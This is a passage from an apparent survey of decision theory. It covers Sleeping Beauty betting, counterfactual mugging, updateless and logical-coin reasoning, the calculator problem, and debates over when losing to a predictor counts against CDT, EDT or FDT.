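which is highest when a is 0 and b is 1/3. She then gains about 9% per experiment over the long run. At even odds, a gambler using this approach, known as the Kelly criterion, stakes the difference between the probabilities of winning and losing. A stake of 1/3 therefore corresponds to a 2/3 probability of tails, and Abramowitz concludes that Beauty should be a thirder.

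He also shows that a thirder is immune to Dutch books if she accepts only bets that increase her growth rate, while a halfer is not. For example, a Sunday bet doubles a halfer's wealth on tails and cuts it to just under 2/3 on heads. At each waking, a second bet multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and by just over 2/3 on tails. Each bet seems to increase her growth rate, but if she takes them all, she loses a tiny amount on heads and about 11% on tails.

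The argument shows how Beauty should bet, but not that she must be a thirder. A halfer who follows EDT knows that whatever fraction she stakes now, she will stake twice if the coin landed tails. She therefore maximises

1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b),

and also stakes 1/3. An EDT thirder would stake 60% and gain only about 1% per experiment, while a CDT halfer would stake nothing. This is the same pattern as with the dollar bets, since the logarithm turns repeated multiplication of wealth into an additive game.

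### Deciding without a credence

If a CDT thirder and an EDT halfer always bet alike, Beauty may not need to settle her credence in order to bet well. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes to choose the bet directly. At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she considers a policy of paying £x. If all the money will go to one cause, she values the policy at

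1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she wants her later selves to buy whenever the price is below £2/3. Armstrong assumes that she can commit herself on Sunday to doing so, as long as her later selves remember the commitment and share her goals. She needs only the ordinary probability of the coin toss.

The answer changes if she treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as separate people and cares about their average welfare. Tails then counts as a gain of 1 − x instead of 2(1 − x), so she should pay at most £1/2.

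| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| One cause that all the money serves | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her selves | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her selves | £1/2 |
| Only herself, identified by her body | £2/3 |
| Only herself, identified by her psychology | £1/2 |

The last two rows are easiest to understand in a variant with no Sunday Beauty, where the researchers create one person after heads and two after tails. If a person identifies herself by her body, she doesn't care about a heads world in which the researchers created the other person instead. She therefore gives a loss on heads half the weight. She counts only her own gain on tails, so her price is £2/3. If she identifies herself by her psychology, she cares about whoever exists after heads, so she gives the loss its full weight and her price is £1/2.

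The bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads has the same odds as a coupon priced at 60p. A Beauty who cares about total welfare accepts the bet, and one who cares about average welfare refuses it. The earlier verdict in favour of the bet therefore depended on assuming that all the money went into one account. Armstrong likewise points out that Hitchcock's and Briggs's arguments rely on an assumption about how much Beauty's selves value each other. A participant in the online discussion *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* draws a similar distinction between betting for the benefit of the Beauty who wakes on Wednesday and betting for one's own pleasure.

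Averaging makes Beauty's price depend on people who have nothing to do with the bet. If she includes one bystander in the average, she should pay up to about 57p. With ten bystanders the limit is about 65p, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as the number of bystanders grows. A similar problem affects halfers who treat themselves as a random member of some group of observers, since their credence depends on which group they choose.

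Armstrong's full theory, anthropic decision theory, extends this approach to agents that are not identical. Such agents look for a "self-confirming linking", a claim about how their choices relate that becomes true if they all believe it. Suppose each of Beauty's selves has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. At any price below £2/3, or more than 5p above it, they can safely assume they will choose alike. At prices between £2/3 and 5p above it, they can't safely assume this, because the assumption would lead a self who likes the colour to buy and one who doesn't to refuse.

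A follower of CDT could object that assuming linked choices brings in evidential reasoning without an argument for it. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a follower of CDT, would want its future copies to reason this way. That explains why Beauty would choose anthropic decision theory on Sunday, but it gives her less reason to follow the theory on waking if she is selfish and doesn't care what her Sunday self wanted. Armstrong claims only that agents who adopt the theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

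## Should an agent pay in counterfactual mugging?

Sleeping Beauty's bets pay off at wakings that may really happen, whereas in counterfactual mugging the only reward for paying lies in an outcome the agent knows did not occur. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what the agent would do even in a situation that never arises.

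Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100.

Judged in advance, paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. If Omega predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy R, paying is better whenever R exceeds 0.505. With R at 0.99, paying has an expected value of $4,900 and refusing has one of $50. Refusing is worth more than nothing because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer.

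Nesov ruled out some easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, and learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to make a binding promise. He also ruled out appealing to the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome happens in some branch of reality. In his version, the coin lands tails in almost all branches, which leaves few other selves to collect the $10,000.

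### What each theory recommends

An agent following EDT refuses to pay because, given that it has seen tails, it expects paying to leave it $100 poorer with no chance of the prize. An agent following CDT also refuses, because paying now cannot cause Omega to have given it anything. An agent following UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

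FDT implies that the agent should pay, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the problem in their paper on the theory. They say that agents following FDT always act as they would have precommitted to act, even if they do badly in the world they actually observe. Their formula gives the same result. The agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned "pay" on the input "tails". Omega's prediction depends on that output but the coin toss doesn't, so the agent calculates that paying has an expected value of $4,950.

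FDT treats Omega's prediction as depending on the agent's decision, and it evaluates that decision without conditioning on what the agent has observed. Only the second idea matters here, because an agent that used just the first could still rule out heads after seeing tails, compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse to pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes a similar point about choosing a rule instead of a single act. To act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on its observations. Choosing a rule isn't enough because, given tails, the rule "pay on tails" is worth −$100, the same as the act of paying.

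| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| EDT | Takes one box | Refuses |
| EDT without updating on observations | Takes one box | Pays |
| FDT and UDT | Take one box | Pay |

EDT and UDT agree in Newcomb's problem because the agent learns nothing before choosing, so one-boxing has the same expected value ex ante as it does at the time of choice. Likewise, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that ignoring observations makes no difference in a game between twins who each make a single decision without observing anything first.

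EDT and UDT recommend different actions in two problems described earlier, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's desert. But counterfactual mugging is the harder test of UDT. In Parfit's desert, the traveller who pays her driver is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the agent that pays Omega gets nothing for it and would be $100 richer if it were an agent that refuses.

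### The case for paying

An agent that knew about the game in advance would want to bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which it owes a third party $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Agents following any of the four theories would sign if they could do so before Omega had modelled them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had committed, without needing a contract. They add that the correct theory should recommend its own use, while CDT recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas. Soares and Fallenstein likewise observe that CDT would prescribe roughly this practice of choosing policies for an agent's later selves, to stop them drifting from its present aims.

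Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Suppose that Omega let the agent authorise a payment of $100 on tails before finding out how the coin had landed. An agent following EDT would authorise it, because doing so is evidence that Omega predicted it would pay. It expects $4,950 if it decides without seeing the coin and nothing if it looks first, so it should be willing to pay almost $4,950 to avoid looking. An agent following UDT wouldn't pay to avoid looking, because it would hand over the $100 on tails either way.

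One commenter on Nesov's post gives a more ordinary example. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and one of the last two tickets is the winner. You are out when the seller comes to your house, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that Bob is a friend who might do the same again, so repaying him brings future benefits. The commenter also doesn't say whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him for a losing ticket. Without that condition, whether you get the prize doesn't depend on your willingness to pay.

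The original problem is also easy if paying brings future benefits. If Omega played the game 100 times, an agent that always paid would expect to make $495,000. Suppose that Omega judged the agent by its record, so that refusing once would forfeit the prize at the next visit. Even a CDT agent would then pay if it thought the chance of another visit was above about 2%. This may explain why people find paying more natural when they imagine Omega as a regular part of life. In Nesov's version, Omega visits only once, so the agent can't justify paying by future benefits.

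*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game, with no coin toss, that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob is left at even odds. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25. To get the better average, Alice has to give up 25 cents when her card is low, though hiding low cards benefits her only when her card is high.

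### Paying whichever way the coin lands

The LessWrong writers Chris Leong and cousin_it independently proposed a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
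| Always pays | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pays only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pays only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays is certain to net $9,900, while one that never pays is certain to get nothing. An agent that refuses can no longer say that a different policy would have benefited only a merely possible self.

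An agent following CDT still refuses. Once it has seen heads, its prize depends on what it would have done on tails, and paying now doesn't change that. An agent following EDT may pay, for the same reason that Conitzer's Beauty accepted bets in a white room. If paying after heads is evidence that the agent would also have paid after tails, then paying is worth the $100 as long as it raises the probability of that by more than one percentage point. In Nesov's version, such evidence can't help because the agent already knows it won't get a prize.

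The symmetric game shows that an agent can lose money for certain by ignoring what it would have done after another result. It doesn't prove that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. In the symmetric game, paying $100 after one result still earns the prize for the opposite result, and an agent that could refuse on the actual result alone would end up with an extra $100.

### The chance of being Omega's simulation

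Omega may find out what the agent would do on tails by running a simulation in which the coin has landed tails. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation has a causal reason to cooperate. Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only if the real coin lands heads. Exactly one instance then sees tails in either case, so it is natural for the agent to give each role a credence of 1/2. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth

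1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

which is also the ex ante figure. If Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, there are three possible instances that see tails. With a credence of 1/3 in each, paying is worth $3,300. An agent following CDT therefore pays in both cases, and would do so at any credence above 1/101 that it is the simulation of a real agent whose coin landed heads.

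However, an agent in this position does not know that the coin landed tails. The argument also assumes that Omega lies to the people it simulates, since the simulation has been told something false. If Omega is honest with them too, or predicts without creating anyone, an agent that sees tails can be sure that paying will not win the prize. The argument therefore gives agents who might be simulations a reason to pay, but it leaves open whether an agent should pay for the sake of a world it knows is not actual.

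### The case against paying

An agent who refuses to pay can accept all the calculations so far. She can agree that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but consider this irrelevant because it landed tails. A defender of paying may care how things would have gone for other possible selves, but the problem does not require the agent to share that concern, just as a selfish Beauty was not required to care what her Sunday self wanted.

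The argument from commitment also has a gap, because the agent never committed to paying. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box usually finds that Omega foresaw this and filled the box. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that acts as if it were free to refuse finds that it was, and keeps its $100. It can regret that Omega would probably not have rewarded it if the coin had landed heads, and still have no reason to pay on tails.

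A more general objection is that paying can be irrational even if it is good to be the kind of agent who pays. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that a decision theory should say which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how someone should program an AI. One reply to the post objected that this wins the argument by definition. Still, defenders of paying need a reason to judge an act by the policy it belongs to after the other parts of that policy have ceased to matter.

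One possible reason is that people think about how to decide before they have to. Someone who reads about counterfactual mugging today has not yet seen Omega's coin, and can see that a policy of paying will do better in any future case. If they adopt that policy and keep it, they will pay when Omega comes. This argument is strong for muggings that have not started, but weaker for an agent that has never considered the matter and already faces a coin that landed tails, which is the case Nesov described.

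Larger stakes make refusal more tempting. Suppose Omega would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails and Omega asks for one of the agent's hands. The bargain may have been excellent before the toss, but many people who would pay $100 would keep the hand. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined Omega asking for the murder of 15 people in return for a benefit to humanity that never came. One replied that anyone who seemed to face this offer would more likely have gone insane. That is a good reason to doubt the offer, but it doesn't settle what to do if the offer is real.

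*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses Bomb, a case with the same trade-off but higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, which Omega put there because it predicted that this person would take the right-hand box. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left-hand box, since a policy of taking it saves $100 and almost never leads to an explosion. Ex ante, this policy is better for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, but a person who already sees the bomb faces certain death by following it. The policy turns out badly far more often in counterfactual mugging, where half of all payers end up handing Omega their $100.

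### Which earlier standpoint should bind?

An agent that refuses to update still needs some starting credences. If h is its starting credence that the coin would land heads, paying is the better policy when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100,

or when h is above 1/101. Starting from before the toss, h is 1/2 and the agent pays. Starting from just after Omega's announcement, h is 0 and it refuses. An agent following UDT would therefore refuse if its starting credences already included the result, and a designer who had seen the coin land tails would have no financial reason to build an agent that paid.

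Choosing a standpoint is also hard for an agent that cannot list in advance every situation it might face. *Embedded Agency* describes UDT as an elegant solution to many problems, but says it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A person whom Omega asks for $100 may never have held a view about such a game. They can work out what credences an earlier self would have had after hearing the rules but not the result, though nobody ever held those credences.

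The choice of standpoint matters more when a predictor rewards refusal. A comment on Nesov's post describes such a predictor, No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega predicts what the agent would have done if it had never met No-mega and Omega had asked for $100. It gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have refused and nothing if the agent would have paid. The agent makes no choice when it meets No-mega.

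Suppose that a box releases No-mega with probability p, and otherwise releases Omega, who plays the usual game. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better if p is below about 33%. (A commenter who did this sum got 9/29, or about 31%, by treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

In the discussion, one commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, the agent can be almost certain that Omega exists and can ignore No-mega. Another commenter objected that a UDT agent isn't supposed to update this way. The agent can act differently in different circumstances, but No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega, so the reward counts towards that decision whether or not No-mega turns up. The better reply is that the agent had little reason to expect No-mega in the first place.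 It had about as much reason to expect an opposite being that rewards people who would pay Omega, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. The objector accepted this and said he had wrongly assumed that a response to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists.

This defence depends on the agent starting with sensible credences. Suppose it starts with p at 1/2, which makes refusing worth $5,000 and paying worth $2,475, and then finds overwhelming evidence that nobody like No-mega has ever existed. An agent that updates would drop No-mega from its calculations, and could then ask what commitment to make about future visits from Omega. An agent that keeps its original standpoint goes on refusing, because refusing earns money in the worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

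Martín Soto, who has worked with Abram Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, considers trapped priors like this a serious problem. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he accepts that an agent should not update if it only wants to maximise expected value according to a fixed prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors and partly because of failures to coordinate. For example, two agents dividing $100 might each commit, before learning anything about the other, to demanding $80. Both would then get nothing, although either could have done better by letting its demand depend on what it learned.

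One reader replied that trapped priors come from bad reasoning about evidence, and that not updating is the general remedy for information that would hurt an agent. This reply works for an agent whose prior already covers the relevant possibilities well, but not for one whose prior was badly wrong about them. Researchers have looked for partial commitments that let an agent revise its prior after some kinds of discoveries, but the more it can revise, the less it can benefit from being predictable.

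### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov later replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had it found the digit to be even. The digit is 8, but an agent that hasn't worked this out has logical uncertainty, which Bloom and Demski define in *Logical Uncertainty* as uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply. Their example is whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, where a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros. The natural credence is 1/2, although logic already fixes the answer. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin flip is called a logical coin.

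Omega's prediction is now harder to make. Suppose Omega uses an odd digit, such as the 10,001st, which is 5. To decide whether to pay the agent, Omega has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. If Omega just runs the agent's program, the program will calculate the digit and find that it is odd. An agent could exploit this by paying only on odd digits. Omega would then give it the prize whenever the digit was odd, and the agent would refuse to pay whenever the digit was even.

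To prevent this, Nesov has Omega edit the program, replacing the result of the calculation with "even", and then run the rest. The crafty agent then refuses to pay, so it gets no prize. An agent that cannot tell whether Omega has edited it might reason that "even" could be either the true result or one that Omega inserted. It can act as if it did not know the true result, without believing that the digit of pi could have been different.

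There may not always be one correct way to make the edit. A calculation of one digit may be a separate part of the program that is easy to find and replace, but the fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything an agent knows about numbers, so what it would do if 1 were even may depend on how Omega chooses to edit the program. Nesov thought the idea could extend to such cases but agreed that the edit would be hard. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) raised a related difficulty with Omega simply telling the agent that the digit is even and seeing what it does. If the agent checks the digit, it will find that Omega is wrong, and there may be no fact about what it would have done if it had checked and found the digit even.

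One suggestion in that discussion was to compare proofs. If the digit is odd, the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" is true because its first half is false, and so is "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", so both can be proved. But if the agent's program makes it pay on "even", the first statement may have a short proof that follows the program, while any proof of the second requires calculating the digit. Omega could go by the statement with the shorter proof. Another commenter asked why an agent should be penalised if someone finds a very short way to calculate the digit. He suggested that a fact with such a short proof may not work as a coin, because even an agent planning in advance would have worked it out before committing itself.

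### What "before" means for a mathematical fact

An agent can ask what it would have wanted before a coin was tossed. The 10,000th digit of pi has always been 8, so the nearest equivalent is the time before the agent calculated it. That depends on the agent, since a fast computer may know the digit almost at once, while a person may never find out.

Some writers therefore order facts by "logical time", in which facts that take less computation to find come earlier. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), the user jessicata describes a logically updateless agent as one that commits to useful policies early in logical time. Predictors with even a little computing power can then work out what it will do. Logical time gives "before" a meaning, but the agent still has to decide how early to commit. If it commits too early, it knows hardly any mathematics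 when it chooses, but if it waits too long, it may already have calculated the digit.

The problem becomes practical when a weaker reasoner builds a stronger one. Suppose an AI must write a program to play Omega's game on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. For the AI, choosing a program that pays is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With a credence of 1/2, the AI accepts the bet, so it wants a program that pays. But if the program calculates that the digit is even, this is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and it sees no reason to hand over the $100.

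*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that the program should inherit a "logical prior" from its creator, a set of starting credences about mathematical statements that the creator could not settle. In counterfactual mugging, the program would pay on the basis of those credences. If offered a straightforward bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit and bet on the right answer. The theory would need a way to tell when a calculation helps the agent and when the agent would do better not to use the result. The notes leave open how to do this.

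An agent with a logical prior also seems committed to paying for the sake of worlds where arithmetic is different. Many people who would pay if Omega used a digit of pi would not pay if it used 1 + 1 = 2. A commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* would probably pay for suitably complex facts, because he identifies with the self who, a moment ago, did not know the answer. That earlier self couldn't rewrite his own brain to guarantee the payment, and would have had to spend effort binding his later self if he couldn't trust him to pay. Nobody remembers being unsure that 1 + 1 = 2, so there is no recent self whose wishes would be a reason to pay. This fits the different reactions, but it also means that two agents with the same goals should treat the same fact differently if one of them learned it longer ago.

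*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points to a deeper doubt in an appendix of Soto's 2023 draft on logically updateless decisions, where he says that such a standpoint seems metaphysically impossible. A world where an odd digit is even contains a contradiction. An agent that reasons only a little about this world may find it coherent, but further calculation will eventually prove that the digit is odd as well. By 2023 Soto was interested in whether an agent could examine such a world in a way that would stay stable as the agent applied more computing power.

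Some commenters tried to justify paying without assuming that the agent cares about impossible worlds. In one version, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A digit of pi puts the paperclip agent in control, and it can make 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argued that it should make the staples, because in a large enough universe the same offer is being made elsewhere with the roles reversed, and staple-lovers who reason the same way will make vast numbers of paperclips. This bargain benefits agents that actually exist. But it gives an isolated agent no reason to pay, and Nesov made the deal unique in order to isolate the agent.

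### Who chose the fact?

With a logical coin, a predictor can also choose the result. If Omega knows the digits of pi, it can pick only even ones and ask for $100 each time. An agent that gives every unknown digit a credence of 1/2 of being even would pay $10,000 over 100 such games and never win. Omega exploits the same selection effect when it offers bets only on an agent's false beliefs.

Let q be the agent's credence that Omega chose the digit because it was even, and suppose that otherwise Omega chose without regard to the answer. A policy of paying is then worth

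(1 − q) × $4,950 − q × $100,

which is positive if q is below about 98%. The prize is so large that an agent should refuse only if it is nearly certain of a trick. With a prize of $300, the average value of a fair game would be $100, and the limit would fall to 50%.

Nesov answered that Omega is not trying to win and decides to play regardless of the digit. The commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* would pay only if he had some proof that nobody had chosen the fact against him, and he was not sure such a proof was possible. A participant in the 2012 discussion suggested that Omega could toss a real coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit would trigger the demand. If the agent could verify the toss, it would be paying for an ordinary random event, even if the digit later became obvious. A verified toss removes the risk of exploitation, but it also removes most of what made the logical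 coin puzzling, because the agent can then ask what it would have wanted before the toss.

### The calculator problem

Nesov also devised a problem about how far knowledge gained in one possible world applies to another. A student has to say whether a number Q is even. The formula for Q is too complicated to work out by hand, and the student has no reason to favour either answer. An old calculator gives the correct answer 99% of the time and errs at random. It shows "even", so the student writes "even". Omega then asks the student to consider the same test with the same formula, but with "odd" on the display, and to decide what Omega should write on the answer sheet in that case.

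It is tempting to say "even". The student is 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in both cases, so if the display had shown "odd", the calculator would probably have been wrong. An updateless calculation gives the opposite answer. Out of 1,000 such tests, the results would on average be:

| | Q is even | Q is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator shows "even" | 495 | 5 |
| Calculator shows "odd" | 5 | 495 |

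If the order applies to all 500 sheets where the display shows "odd", writing "odd" is correct on 495 of them and writing "even" is correct on five. A student who had to give the order before using the calculator would choose "odd".

Commenters disagreed about whether the student's observation should count. One argued that the choice was close to a tie. He held Q fixed and imagined 100 possible runs of the calculator, 99 of which show the right answer. Omega picks one run at random and lets the student in that run decide what to write for the runs with the opposite display. The student has a 99% chance of having the right answer and being able to correct one sheet, and a 1% chance of having the wrong answer and spoiling 99, so the expected gain and loss are equal. He preferred to write "odd" because it carried less risk.

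Nesov replied that the student should not begin by assuming that Omega might have appeared after either display. The disagreement comes down to when Omega makes the offer, as the average number of correct sheets out of 100 shows:

| When Omega appears | Each sheet follows its own display | All sheets follow the display that Omega's student saw |
|---|---|---|
| After a run picked at random | 99 | 99 |
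| Only after "even" | 99 | 50 |

If Omega appears only after "even", the order "write 'even'" puts "even" on all 100 sheets, so they are all right if Q is even and all wrong if Q is odd. The student can't use the "even" display to justify the order, because Omega would have obtained the same order from a mistaken run. As in counterfactual mugging, the student has to judge the order as part of a policy that also applies when the evidence points the other way.

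Nesov considered this calculation straightforward and was more interested in why the first answer seems so natural. People normally treat a calculator reading as knowledge about Q itself, which they can use when thinking about any situation that involves Q. He also described a harder case, where the student has used a method that is wrong once in a trillion times, and the counterfactual student has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten. The two results disagree, and Nesov still recommends writing the old calculator's answer on the counterfactual sheet. That recommendation depends heavily on Omega's rule. If Omega could equally have appeared after the opposite result, the reliable method's answer would almost never be wrong, while the calculator's would be wrong on a tenth of the sheets.

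## When does losing to a predictor count against a decision theory?

One-boxers usually end up much richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" An argument against CDT is named after this question.

The simplest form of the argument is that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing returns $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this begs the question, because "expected return" here means the average return given each choice, which EDT maximises and causalists say an agent should not. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not.

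Since Gibbard and Harper's work in 1978, causalists have instead argued that one-boxers end up richer because they had better opportunities. James Joyce adds that, whatever box B contains, CDT recommends the option that pays more and EDT does not.

Wells illustrates the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he throws away $1,000 every month, and nobody would take his wealth as a sign of good judgement. According to Wells, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, it rewards that property just as the observer rewards blue eyes.

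The analogy shows that being richer doesn't always mean being more rational, but the two cases differ. Blue already knows his eye colour, so his choice gives him no new evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. A follower of FDT would add that the result of a scan good enough to forecast people's reasoning depends on how they reason, while their eye colour does not.

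### A loss under equal opportunities

Wells accepts that wealth is evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and he devised a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, to meet that condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is obviously foolish, but a predictor then forecasts what the agent will do and sets a light:

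| | Predictor expects the agent to take the box for free | Predictor expects the agent to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Light on half the time |
| Box contains the bill | Light on half the time | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose that the predictor never errs and the agent sees that the light is on. If it pays for the box, the predictor expected this, so the box must contain the cheque and the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the bill, and it gains on average

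2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

An agent following EDT therefore pays. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000 for certain, so the agent pays in that case too. Because it can foresee that looking at the light would lead to an average loss of $2,000, it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. An agent following CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

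Everyone has an even chance of the cheque, so followers of EDT can't blame their circumstances. Wells concludes that this time the poorer agents are the irrational ones. A defender of EDT could reply, as Ahmed and Price did about Mary's baseball bets, that among people who see the same light, those who pay for the box do better. But the EDT agent has just spent $2,000 to avoid becoming one of those people. Agents following FDT or UDT do as well as the CDT agent, because the light depends on their decision and the contents of the box do not.

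### A predictor can punish any theory

Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options, and followers of CDT a choice between excellent ones. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. One of his readers, artifax, replied that no decision theory can protect an agent from being punished for following it, so this hardly counts against FDT.

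*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) argues that for any decision theory, some problem that seems fair makes trouble for it. As an invented example, suppose a predictor works out whether theory X recommends the left or the right box in this very problem, and puts $100 in the other one. Everyone chooses between the same two boxes, and the payoff depends on which box they take, not on which theory they follow. If X recommends the left box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the right box gets $100. Recommending the right box would not help, because the money would then be in the left one. X could permit either box, but Skalse notes about a similar response that following the theory would then not be enough to guarantee doing as well as everyone else.

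Since every theory does worse than some rival somewhere, a critic who points to a loss must also explain why that loss matters.

### Three tests of a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. As Schwarz quotes them, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". This excludes problems in which someone pays agents according to the theory they hold. It also seems to exclude No-mega, who rewards an agent for what it would do if it met someone else. The problem with the left and right boxes is harder to exclude, since any two agents who pick the same box receive the same money.

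Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can always come out ahead. They ask instead whether an agent loses money voluntarily, meaning that it could have declined to buy and lost nothing. Suppose each of the two boxes costs $1 and people can buy neither. An EDT agent that knows the predictor has targeted EDT expects any box it buys to be empty, so it keeps its dollar. It misses a profit that others make, but it loses nothing. If the predictor targets CDT, the problem becomes a version of Adversarial Offer, and the CDT agent buys a box even though it could have declined.

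Together with the test of equal opportunities, this gives three ways to judge CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem and Adversarial Offer.

| Test | Newcomb's problem | Adversarial Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Did all agents have the same opportunities? | No. One-boxers usually face a full box B | No. Someone who would decline usually faces two full boxes, and a buyer usually faces one |
| Does the outcome depend only on what the agent does or would do? | Yes | Yes |
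| Does the agent lose money it could have kept by walking away? | No. A two-boxer leaves with at least $1,000 | Yes, 25 cents on average |

By the first test, neither loss counts against CDT. That seems too lenient on the buyer in Adversarial Offer. His opportunities were worse than those of someone who would decline, but they were still good, because at least one box always contained $3 and he could have kept his dollar. By the second test, both losses count against CDT. By the third, only the loss in Adversarial Offer does.

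Schwarz objects that the second test leaves "depends" unexplained. If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence about it, EDT will often do better than FDT. If dependence requires the agent's control, a causalist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He vaguely sees a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* likewise calls the claims about FDT's performance "unhelpfully vague" and finds them implausible on any more precise reading.

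The third test also doesn't specify when to judge the loss. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after tails hands over $100 it could have kept, but before the toss the same policy was worth $4,950 in expectation. Paying therefore fails the test when judged after the toss but not before it. Adversarial Offer mostly avoids this difficulty, because the buyer expects a loss the day before and again as soon as he has paid, and thinks otherwise only while he is choosing.

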